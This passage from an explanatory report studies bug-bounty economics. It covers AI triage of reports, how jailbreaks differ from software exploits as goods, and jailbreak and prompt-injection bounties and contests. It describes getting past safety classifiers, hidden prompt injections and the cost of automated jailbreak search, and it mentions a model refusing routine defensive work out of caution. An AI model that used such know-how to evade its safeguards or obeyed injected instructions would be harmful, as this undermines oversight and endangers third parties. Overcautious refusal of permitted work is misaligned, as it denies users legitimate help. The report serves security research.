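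The vendor first posts its bounty. Expert researchers then see the bounty and what taking part requires, which may include building a demonstration, risking a deposit or giving up anonymity. They join until one more researcher could not expect to earn enough to justify meeting those requirements. Finally, researchers and attackers choose how hard to search. The number of attackers stays at ten because they don't submit reports, so the rules for submitting them don't apply.

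The vendor's cost is

damage from attacks + bounties paid + β × researchers' total search effort

where β is the triage burden. It combines the number of reports that a unit of search effort produces with the cost of handling each one.

In the main example, there is a 50% chance that a severe flaw exists. An attack costs the vendor 30, a successful attacker gains 96, and the bounty is 20.46, all in arbitrary units. The table shows the effect of the platform raising the cost of taking part by 36% without changing the bounty. The combined chances and total effort are calculated from the published figures.

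| | Looser rules | Stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of taking part | 0.1285 | 0.1750 |
| Expert researchers | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Search effort per researcher | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Total search effort | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Chance that a given researcher finds an existing flaw first | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Chance that any researcher does | 44% | 20% |
| Chance that any attacker does | 58% | 81% |
| Vendor's cost without triage | 13.10 | 14.28 |

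(The chances for researchers and attackers add up to slightly more than 100% because of the formula the model uses for the race.)

A modest rise in the cost of taking part drives out two-thirds of the researchers. Because so many people compete for one prize, each departure only slightly improves the prospects of those who stay, and many must leave before taking part is worthwhile again. Those who remain have fewer rivals, search harder and win more often. A platform that judged its rules by its active researchers' success rate or average earnings would conclude that the rules were working, even as attackers won more of the races.

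When the triage burden β is zero, stricter rules raise the vendor's cost by 1.18. Damage from attacks grows by about 3.6, while bounty payments fall by about 2.4 because researchers win less often. Stricter rules also reduce the researchers' total effort by about 5.6, which saves the vendor 5.6β in triage. This saving offsets the extra cost when β is about 0.21, and above that stricter rules benefit the vendor. At a burden of 0.4, for example, they cut its cost by 1.05.

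The rules hurt vendors more when they have more to lose from an attack. With no triage burden, the rules raise the vendor's cost by 0.51 if an attack costs 10 and by 11.01 if it costs 100. The triage burden at which the rules start to lower the vendor's cost rises from 0.12 to 0.85. When an attack costs 100, the posted bounty no longer attracts any researchers once the rules tighten, so the vendor loses the whole program.

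In the main example, a vendor that resets its bounty after the rules tighten never gains from the change. It can reduce reports more cheaply by lowering the bounty than by having the platform make researchers' work harder. At a triage burden of 0.2, the vendor's best response to the stricter rules is to raise the bounty from 17.3 to 19.7. The number of researchers still falls from 15 to about 6, and the vendor's total cost rises from 14.56 to 14.99.

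Oyama and colleagues found an exception. If researchers would take part even without a bounty, the vendor can't reduce reports further by paying less, and stricter rules can help. Curl and Node.js are in roughly that position, since both pay nothing and still receive many reports. The model therefore supports restricting entry more strongly for volunteer projects than for a company with a large bounty it could adjust.

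### How far to trust the result

The model assumes that every report comes from someone genuinely searching for severe flaws and costs the same to handle, so it leaves out the rules' main benefit, which is reducing spam. In the main example, removing spam would have to save the vendor 1.18, or about 4% of the cost of an attack, to make up for the researchers it lost. If an attack would cost $1 million, that is about $39,000, or the cost of checking 350 worthless reports at 45 minutes each. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports of all kinds in the first half of 2026, so a program like Elastic's could easily save enough if the rules kept out mostly spam.

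The numbers are also examples, taken to match those in Gal-Or and colleagues' paper rather than estimated from real programs. With these numbers, attackers are likely to win most races, although they are known to exploit only a few percent of published flaws. When Oyama and colleagues lowered the attackers' gain so that attackers won between 5% and 50% of races, the burden at which rules begin to help fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. Stricter rules would then leave a vendor with a burden of 0.2 about as well off or better off, instead of slightly worse off. Oyama and colleagues note that the true thresholds could be higher, because attackers can find a flaw first without being caught using it.

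Losing researchers matters only if they would have found the same flaws as attackers. Oyama and colleagues cite research on Chrome and Firefox that found systematic differences between the flaws attackers exploit and those bounty hunters report. If the two groups search in different places, driving away researchers does less to help attackers. AI may be increasing the overlap between the flaws they find, because people who use the same models tend to find the same flaws.

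A vendor can run a rough check on its own records without estimating β. Attackers can gain at most the severe flaws that researchers stop reporting, so a rule has certainly helped if

savings on triage and bounties > cost of an attack × fall in valid severe reports

Suppose a new rule saves $60,000 a year, and the vendor receives two fewer valid reports of severe flaws. If an attack costs $20,000, the rule has paid for itself even if attackers exploited both flaws. If an attack costs $100,000, this comparison can't show whether the rule saved money, because attackers may have found neither flaw. Waiting to measure the change in attacks would take too long. Oyama and colleagues calculate that a vendor would need to observe about 112 attacks to detect the increase in their main example, compared with 13 reports to detect the fall in reporting.

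### Judging each report instead

Filtering out worthless reports saves triage time, but real filters also reject some valid reports, which makes the program less attractive to the researchers who sent them. If a filter wrongly rejects 9% of valid reports, a $500 reward for a real flaw is worth an average of $455 to the researcher who reports it.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues measured such mistakes in *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025). They collected 9,942 published HackerOne reports, 8,542 of which reviewers had accepted, and had AI models classify a test sample of 1,989 as valid or invalid. They first trained RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, on the remaining reports. In a separate test on reports about leaked information, they also gave GPT-5 up to three similar past reports with their outcomes and the reason for any rejection.

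| Model | Invalid reports rejected | Valid reports wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28% | 9% |
| DeepSeek | 44% | 15% |
| RoBERTa, trained on past reports | 43% | 4% |
| GPT-5 with past examples (leaked information only) | 86% | 11% |

GPT-5 agreed with the reviewers on 82% of reports in the main test. Accepting every report would have scored about 86%, because most published reports are valid. Giving the model past examples improved its judgments, but telling it which of the vendor's systems were in scope made them worse.

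Vendors' actual inboxes contain a larger share of bad reports. Suppose 25 of every 100 are valid, as on HackerOne in March 2026. With GPT-5's error rates after seeing past examples, the filter would reject 64 of the 75 invalid reports and about 3 of the 25 valid ones. Engineers would read 33 reports instead of 100. At 45 minutes each and $150 an hour, this saves about $7,500, or $2,800 for every real flaw the filter discards. That is reasonable for minor flaws, but not if a discarded flaw would do $20,000 of harm. The error rates come from published reports about one kind of flaw, and models newer than GPT-5 may do better.

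Elastic uses an AI agent to analyze each report that passes HackerOne's own AI screening. A second AI reviewer assesses the report before seeing the agent's conclusion. If the report looks promising, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on a temporary machine. The whole process costs about $2 per report. On 764 reports with known outcomes, the system's conclusions matched those of Elastic's engineers 85% of the time.

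That figure doesn't measure how many real flaws the system would reject. Elastic says that on a sample of 300 reports, five rounds of adjustments raised the system's precision from 52% to 68%. After those adjustments, engineers had still turned down about a third of the reports it favored. It also underrated reports of cross-site scripting, a common flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's web page. Elastic has not yet published results for new reports, and a human still makes every final decision. The filter costs $2 per report and can save time despite its errors, because an engineer who starts from its analysis can decide in minutes.

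AI models also have trouble judging how serious a flaw is. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a platform for open-source projects, where vendors and researchers had agreed on the severity. The models rated at least 45% of the reports too high, regardless of how the prompt was worded. When the prompt included a few examples, no model recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws. A vendor that prioritized repairs by these ratings would give some minor flaws the same priority as dangerous ones.

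The wording of a report seems to cause part of the problem. Elastic found that in more than 30% of analyses, early versions of its AI system repeated the sender's description without checking it. Senders have an incentive to describe flaws as critical, so Cantina penalizes exaggeration. Malicious senders can also hide instructions to the AI in the text. Elastic's agent therefore can't approve a bounty or send messages to anyone outside the company.

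Writing style is becoming useless as a filter. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports* tells developers to look for signs such as heavy use of emojis and dozens of reports a day from one person, and to give AI-written reports lower priority. That made sense when good reports looked different, but if nearly all reports are AI-written, as the Node.js developer found, the rule gives almost every report lower priority. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes a harder case, in which a model repackages a flaw that developers have already fixed without announcing it. The report is well written and describes a real mistake, and there may be no public record to contradict it.

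Software companies can reduce wrongful rejections by requiring more evidence before their systems reject a report. Splunk's *AI scales bug bounty reports, product knowledge scales triage* describes a system that calls a report a duplicate only if it shares both the cause and the affected operation with an earlier one. If two AI reviewers disagree or the proof is missing, the system gives no verdict. This protects good researchers but leaves more reports for people to read. Splunk does not offer a single accuracy figure. For tools that detect duplicates, HackerOne's *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* puts the accuracy of its suggestions at 80% to 95%, and Bugcrowd claims 98% confidence. Both companies sell these tools, and neither figure measures how many duplicates the tools miss.

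Human decisions are an imperfect standard for any of these systems. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports that had received different verdicts. The researcher with the higher reputation got the better result in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. Reviewers may favor names they know, or experienced researchers may explain the same flaw better. Some pairs also involved different companies, and the same weakness may matter more to one company than to another. If favoritism is part of the cause, track-record rules will reinforce it, because a favorable verdict also raises the score that gets a researcher's next report past screening.

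A vendor can measure its filter's most harmful mistake, rejecting reports of real flaws, by having engineers read a random sample of rejected reports without seeing the AI's verdict or the sender's name. At the error rates in the example of 100 reports, checking 100 rejections would take about 75 hours and should turn up about four reports of real flaws.

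## How jailbreaks differ from software vulnerabilities as goods

The customer who tricked the bookshop's chatbot into naming the murderer has the same options as the finder of the picture bug. But an exploit runs on a victim's machine and gives its owner access to the victim's phone or files, while a jailbreak usually runs on the AI company's machines and gives its owner only the model's help. These two differences explain most of the difference in what a buyer would pay.

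### Every use goes through the company

Buyers pay the most for what Pesoli and colleagues call "exclusive, working capability" with a low risk of detection. A spy agency can use a Chrome exploit for years because Google doesn't see what happens on the target's phone. A hosted model runs on the AI company's servers, so anyone who jailbreaks it sends the jailbreak to the company with each use.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes small AI systems called classifiers that check requests and answers as they pass through, and other defenses that search past use for patterns of misuse. Even if a jailbreak gets past the classifiers, a later review may find it, and the company then has its full text.

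A jailbreak wears out with use as well as with time, because each use gives the AI company a chance to notice it. Suppose the company notices one use in a hundred. The jailbreak then lasts for 100 uses on average, or ten days for someone who uses it ten times a day. If its owner sells it to nine other people who use it as often, it lasts one day. A seller can't promise to keep the jailbreak from the company, and a buyer who shares it makes it stop working sooner. Outsiders don't know the detection rate, and a careful user who asks few questions might escape notice for a long time.

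Jailbreaks are also hard to search for in private. Someone looking for flaws in Chrome can test it on their own computer, but someone testing a hosted model sends every failed attempt to the company that runs it. D'Antoine worried that a researcher who uses another company's model to find a software flaw may reveal the flaw to that company. For a jailbreak, that company is also the vendor. Finders can avoid this problem by searching on a model that runs on their own computer, if the jailbreak also works on the hosted model. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that also worked on leading systems.

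### A fix reaches everyone at once but may not be complete

A company that hosts its model can change it for every user at once, and attackers have no patch to study. This mostly removes the danger that follows a software fix, when attackers can target users who have not installed it.

Fixes for jailbreaks are also less certain than software patches. Adding the missing check to the browser stops every oversized image, while a new classifier only makes a jailbreak fail more often. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If one attempt in a hundred got through and attempts were independent, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The 99 blocked requests would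 also be conspicuous. But Anthropic says that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible", and that software flaws are generally more straightforward to find and patch.

The fix also has a drawback that software patches seldom have, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. If it wrongly stopped one extra request in a thousand, a service handling a million coding requests a day would interrupt its users 1,000 more times. A company might reasonably leave a minor jailbreak alone for that reason, even if fixing it took only an afternoon.

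An AI company can also withdraw its model, which a browser maker can't do with copies already on people's computers. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government learned of the Amazon report and imposed export controls. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone for nearly three weeks, until July 1. Anyone who had bought a jailbreak for Fable 5 would have been unable to use it during that time, whether or not it was the one Amazon found.

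A fix may also weaken in a later version of the model. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna resisted jailbreaks spread over several messages better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every level of attacker effort tested, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. The next month, OpenAI reported that jailbreak resistance had declined in GPT-6.2 and that it had adjusted what the models refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says this partly solved the problem. Old software flaws sometimes return too, but a programmer can usually write a test that catches the same flaw if it does. An AI company can test each new model against old jailbreaks, but a model that resists them may still be vulnerable to slightly different wording. The owner of a jailbreak that has stopped working therefore has some reason to keep it and try it again after the next release.

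Companies that release a model's weights can't fix the copies people have downloaded, so a jailbreak for an open-weight model may work forever. But few people would pay for one, since users can cheaply remove the refusals the model learned in training and switch off any separate filters, as the UK government's AI Security Institute notes in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### Judging whether an answer is harmful

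A machine can confirm a bug in image-processing software, but somebody has to judge the answer a jailbreak produces. The model may have complied but given wrong instructions, or correct ones that are available in any library. UK AISI warns that its measure of compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

Dangerous technical advice from a jailbroken model is harder to check than the ending of a novel. The buyer needs an expert or an experiment to find out whether it is correct, and the experiment may be a crime. An honest company has a similar problem when it decides whether a jailbreak report deserves payment.

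People who have seen the same evidence can disagree about whether a jailbreak is real or how serious it is. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak that Anthropic said was not real. In the Amazon case, the bypass plainly worked. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 blocked out of caution. Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion because its product was off the market, but the government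 did lift the controls.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for settling such arguments. The draft covers only cyberattacks. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The scale makes it easier to see where people disagree, but they still have to assign the scores themselves.

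A jailbreak is easier than an exploit to demonstrate without revealing it, because the buyer can choose the questions and the seller can send back the answers. Miller had to meet his buyers in person with clean hardware to do something similar with an exploit. But the seller of a jailbreak may have produced the answers with another model. A buyer who can't tell the difference could use that other model and wouldn't need the jailbreak.

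### One answer or a whole class of answers

A buyer who wants one answer from a model, such as the ending of a novel, would care little about how long a jailbreak lasts, because they keep the answer even if the company blocks the jailbreak the next day. Similarly, the FBI needed to get into the San Bernardino phone only once. But someone who wants a model's help with hacking for months needs a jailbreak that keeps working on new requests.

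Universal jailbreaks are the closest equivalent to a full exploit chain. On Anthropic's proposed scale, a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, though it can still count as serious if what it reveals is bad enough. A software exploit normally works on one product, and often on only a few versions, whereas a jailbreak might also work on other companies' models. This makes the jailbreak useful in more places, but it also gives more companies a chance to notice and block it.

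The best public comparison shows this kind of transfer has limits. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cyberattacks. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. So none of those hundreds carried over in full to the better-defended models.

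### What a jailbreak costs to find

AI has made it cheaper to search for jailbreaks, as it has for software flaws, but AI companies have also been making their models harder to break. The two trends show up in different measurements.

UK AISI measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak that would get past the biological misuse safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. The first model took ten minutes and the second more than seven hours. At the $100 to $250 an hour that Pesoli and colleagues assume for a software security expert, the cost rose from between $17 and $42 to at least $700 to $1,750. The expert could use a publicly known weakness against the first model. The second required a new jailbreak, which UK AISI expects would take a novice far longer to find.

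FAR.AI failed to find a universal jailbreak for two models in summer 2026, but two models tested in one of the most heavily defended fields can't establish a general trend. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, which doesn't conflict with FAR.AI's result because those systems were released no later than October 2025. UK AISI also found that some very recent models still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that one model could be much easier to break in other fields than in biology.

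FAR.AI measured the cost of automated search for jailbreaks. Its software combined known kinds of attack in many ways and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. For Grok 4.5, it cost $58 to find an attack that drew out harmful information in every field tested, and $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone. The search cost less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two strongest models, FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its software would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

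Even the low cost figures are probably too high for a skilled attacker. FAR.AI assumed little expertise, and found that for some models expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound for one set of tools, and another approach might be cheaper. FAR.AI also withheld some attacks from the test.

The cost of Xint's Chrome search fell so fast because the models improved while the flaw stayed the same, whereas a jailbreaker's target changes too. UK AISI found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is none). It concluded that robustness depends mainly on how much work a company puts into its defenses. FAR.AI reached a similar view because every weakness it found already had a known defense in use at another company.

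The cost of finding a jailbreak can therefore fall at one company and rise at another in the same month. Software vendors also harden their products, as Apple has done with the iPhone. But the cost gap between AI companies is unusually wide for products that do similar work. The estimate for the strongest models was at least 240 times Grok's $58.

### Who would buy one

The companies that make the models are the most obvious buyers of jailbreaks, but few have said they want them. Only 48 of the 264 companies that Piao and colleagues examined mentioned AI flaws in their disclosure policies. Harmful output is what most people fear from a jailbreak, yet only 45% of the policies that addressed it included it in scope.

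A company may still gain more from a private report than any attacker would gain from the jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique offered attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. Yet its discovery led to the suspension of Anthropic's newest product. A vendor that wants to avoid a similar suspension has reason to pay for jailbreaks that criminals would ignore.

Governments pay the most for exploits, but a jailbreak can't do what they buy exploits for, such as opening a suspect's phone. An agency that wants an AI model's help with hacking may also be able to get permission from the developer. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. A hostile government couldn't expect such permission and might value a jailbreak more, but it would have to send its questions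 to an American company, which could expose the operation.

Criminals are the remaining potential buyers, but there is little evidence that they trade jailbreaks. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found that people had overstated the role of jailbroken models in teaching newcomers to hack. Beginners valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and got more use from ready-made scripts than from AI coding tools. Most of those who did adopt AI used ordinary commercial products.

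Low demand is one explanation. Another is that safeguards keep useful jailbreaks scarce, and Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting new harms. But their study appeared in March 2026, before Mythos Preview made AI much better at building exploits, and it left out organized crime groups and governments, which have more money to spend.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) looked for a related product, models with their refusals removed. A search of three underground forums for the names of such models returned 16,106 listings, but filtering and a manual check left only 32 that involved one. Twenty of these (62.5%) promoted finished applications such as WormGPT. In the other 12, users explained how to build something similar at home. Because the search relied on the names of uncensored models, it could have missed people selling jailbreaks for ChatGPT or Claude.

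A finished application makes sense as a product because the seller doesn't have to reveal how it works and can replace a part that stops working without telling the customer. The text of a jailbreak, by contrast, is easy to copy, and plenty of people give theirs away. *Dark LLMs* (2025) reports that one public forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks had about 141,000 members and calls this an expanding market, though forum membership isn't evidence that anyone pays. Some of FAR.AI's successful attacks used parts that a person could find on public forums in about fifteen minutes.

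None of these studies gives a price for a jailbreak or for a stolen account on an AI service. FAR.AI says its dollar figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for it. A stolen account with fewer safeguards would be a direct substitute for a jailbreak, so the price of either would help to estimate the price of the other.

### The open-weight price cap

Even without recorded sales, it is possible to work out a limit on what an attacker should pay. An attacker who can download a capable model and remove its refusals has no reason to pay for the same help from a closed model. The most a jailbreak is worth is the advantage it gives over that free alternative:

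highest price = (value of the closed model's help − cost of running it) − (value of the open model's help − cost of running it)

Open models are often cheaper to use. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. An attacker would do better to use GLM-5.2 for such tasks even if a jailbreak for Opus 4.6 were free.

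Suppose a newer closed model would earn a criminal group $20,000 more a month than the best open one, but cost $9,000 more to run. A jailbreak for the closed model is then worth at most $11,000 a month to the group. If an open model catches up after six months, the jailbreak is worth at most $66,000 in total. If the jailbreak lasts only a month on average, it is worth about $11,000. The group would pay less if it feared that the company would identify its members.

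The argument assumes that open models lack effective safeguards, and the evidence for that is good. UK AISI says safeguards barely affected its tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but not persistently enough to prevent testing. Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing, according to The Decoder.

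It also assumes that open models are only slightly less capable than closed ones. UK AISI found that the two open models it tested trailed the leading closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. But a gap of a few months can be worth a great deal if a breakthrough falls within it. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, brought such a breakthrough in building exploits, and UK AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which UK AISI wrote with a US government center, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models. The cap is therefore loosest just after a big advance, when a jailbreak would do the most harm, and it tightens as open models improve.

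UK AISI tested only hacking and says its findings don't extend to other abilities. It remains uncertain whether the cap is equally low for biology or chemistry.

Closed models can also lower the cap on what an attacker would pay for a jailbreak. If Fable 5 refuses a request, the attacker can try Grok 4.5, for which FAR.AI found a jailbreak that worked in every field for $58. The cap depends on the most useful model the attacker can cheaply get to comply, whether or not its weights are public. One company's weak safeguards therefore reduce what attackers would pay to get past another's, but they don't reduce the harm.

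Anthropic's severity scale follows the same logic. It gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw. Today it would score zero for the same answer, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A Chrome exploit keeps its value until someone exposes it or fixes the flaw, or a cheaper way in appears, but a jailbreak can become worthless without anyone discovering or blocking it, because a free model can now do the same thing.

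The cap doesn't limit what the vendor should pay. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales over a technique that, according to the company's own evidence, gave attackers no advantage.

### Finding the same jailbreak twice

Neither UK AISI nor FAR.AI gives a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks, so there is no figure to compare with RAND's 5.76% a year or Samba's estimate of a third for software vulnerabilities.

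Part of the difficulty is deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. Two people who report the missing check in the browser have found the same mistake, and one fix removes it. But two people may use completely different requests to get the bookshop's chatbot to name the murderer. If one new classifier blocks both requests, it seems reasonable to call them duplicates. If it blocks only one, they are separate flaws, however similar they look. A company or contest organizer could measure rediscovery by building a fix for each successful entry and counting how many other entries it stops.

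Published tests show that old jailbreaks often remain useful. The expert who broke UK AISI's first model in ten minutes relied on a weakness that was already public, and some of FAR.AI's successful attacks combined publicly available parts. Someone who buys a secret jailbreak for a weakly defended model may therefore be paying for something that has a free equivalent.

FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for the two weaker models, which also suggests a dense supply. If so, two finders might rarely find exactly the same one, but secrecy would still be worth little because a buyer who lost one jailbreak could quickly find another. Automated search found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models, so its results can't be used to estimate how often two finders would discover the same one. A universal jailbreak for one of those models could be valuable because it is rare, but its owner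 couldn't reliably estimate how soon somebody else might find it.

### Which conclusions carry over

| Conclusion about software flaws | Does it hold for jailbreaks? |
|---|---|
| AI makes flaws cheaper to find | Yes for weakly defended models; stronger safeguards have raised the cost for others |
| A shorter life lowers the price | Yes, and heavy use shortens the life |
| Buyers pay extra for exclusivity | Doubtful for hosted models, because the company receives every use |
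| Users stay exposed until they install a fix | No for hosted models; released weights can't be recalled |
| A correct fix removes the flaw | Often not; it may only make the jailbreak fail more often |
| Machines can cheaply confirm many findings | Only in part; someone must judge whether the answer gives real help |
| Substitutes limit the price | Yes, and open-weight models make the limit tighter |
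| Governments pay the highest prices | No evidence that they buy jailbreaks |
| Other finders often discover the same flaw | Unknown |

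## Bounty programs for jailbreaks and model-safety flaws

Jailbreaks have few known buyers apart from the AI companies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven of them and found that only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI opened one the next month, though it had once thought the idea unworkable. When it launched its ordinary bug bounty in 2023, it asked researchers to report model-safety issues through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes OpenAI's explanation that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

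### What counts and what it pays

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person who found a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. The prompt had to work in a new chat without setting off OpenAI's moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would earn $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, cut the number of questions to five and dropped the fixed second prize. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private program covering GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward to $50,000. The first two programs reserved the main prize for the first universal jailbreak, but the July announcement offers it for "a universal jailbreak", so it is unclear whether later finders could also earn it.

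Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic pays for each "novel, universal jailbreak" that gets past its classifiers and draws out answers to a set of harmful biological questions. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Anthropic has raised the top reward twice, from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and then to $35,000. It also gives participants free access to a copy of its latest model for testing, which could save anyone running an automated search thousands of dollars.

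Other programs exclude jailbreaks. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public safety bounty, mainly for flaws in its AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). It pays for reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message so that somebody else's agent obeys them. It also pays for reports of leaks of OpenAI's secrets and ways around its account bans. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to Quinn.

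Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The largest rewards are for attacks that make an AI system take harmful actions or leak a user's sensitive data. Google excludes jailbreaks. Its reasons, quoted by Piao and colleagues, include that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. The first reason holds for output such as the ending of a novel, but not for instructions that help the user hurt other people.

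| Program | What earns a reward | Largest reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounty | A universal jailbreak on biological questions | $50,000 |
| Anthropic model-safety bounty | A new universal jailbreak on biological questions | $35,000 |
| Google AI bounty | Hijacked AI products, leaked data, stolen models | $20,000 |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked secrets, evaded account controls | $7,500 |
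| OpenAI security bounty | Conventional security flaws | $172,000 with bonuses |

The last row shows how much more OpenAI will pay for a conventional flaw. In November 2026 it raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than fourfold on average. Pogorelec reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one $100,000. Clear reports earn a multiple of the base reward, and regular contributors earn loyalty bonuses. OpenAI also topped up rewards it had paid in the previous 30 days.

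Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programs with public prices for AI flaws. Twenty priced AI flaws the same as other flaws, nine paid more for them than for most other flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional flaw. One likely reason is that a company can fix conventional flaws more reliably. Another is that a break-in directly harms the company and its customers, while the victims of a biological attack aided by a jailbreak would mostly be other people.

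Of the companies in the same study that exclude AI flaws, eight said that the flaws had no demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, and five that the results were hard to reproduce. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents in the study, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. A bounty may be the wrong remedy for many of these problems, because there is no single defect to fix. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least collect the reports and watch for trends.

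The two companies with universal-jailbreak bounties also made the two models for which FAR.AI could find no universal jailbreak. The two weakest models it tested came from Google, which excludes jailbreaks from its bounty program, and xAI, which had no universal-jailbreak bounty in July 2025. Four models are too few to show that bounties make models safer, and a company that spends heavily on safeguards probably also has more reason to pay people to test them.

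### Gray Swan's contest

AI companies also pay for testing through contests. In October 2026 Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI models for their developers, launched an indirect prompt injection competition with $300,000 in prizes. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, names the sponsors as Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Google's sponsorship is consistent with its bounty rules, because a prompt injection makes an AI agent act against its own user.

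Contestants attacked AI agents in simulated environments, with new scenarios each week until November 2. The rules required a person to direct each AI agent being tested, and Gray Swan would ban anyone who ignored an agent that misbehaved.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people can now do this work. In the first contest, in September 2024, contestants broke some models within minutes and usually broke the best-defended ones within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Attacking an agent today means setting up web pages, files and tools, which takes more technical skill. Gray Swan has kept its community at about 15,000 people, but Fredrikson said it takes a lot of effort to keep it from shrinking.

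AI has made some jailbreak searches very cheap, while the pool of people who can test the best-defended systems has shrunk. Gray Swan is trying to enlarge the pool with beginners' challenges and training certificates, and it invites its best contestants to do paid testing. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become a fairly competent tester without years of experience.

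### Six rewards in OpenAI's safety bounty

The forum post reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded six findings, with an average payment of $250 over the previous three months. By comparison, Infosecurity Magazine reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, or about 12 a month.

How bad six rewarded findings looks depends on when the program started. The post dates it to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it in March 2026, possibly after a trial. The post must have been written before the July 2026 increase, because it gives OpenAI's biology reward as $25,000. Six findings would therefore be roughly two a month or more if the count began in March, but less than one a month if it began the previous July.

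The average payment over those three months was $250, the program's minimum, so every payment must have been $250. OpenAI therefore judged every finding it rewarded in that period to be minor.

The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust. Fredrikson's claim that AI companies have made their models much harder to break partly supports this. If the explanation is right, outsiders looked for serious flaws and found only small ones.

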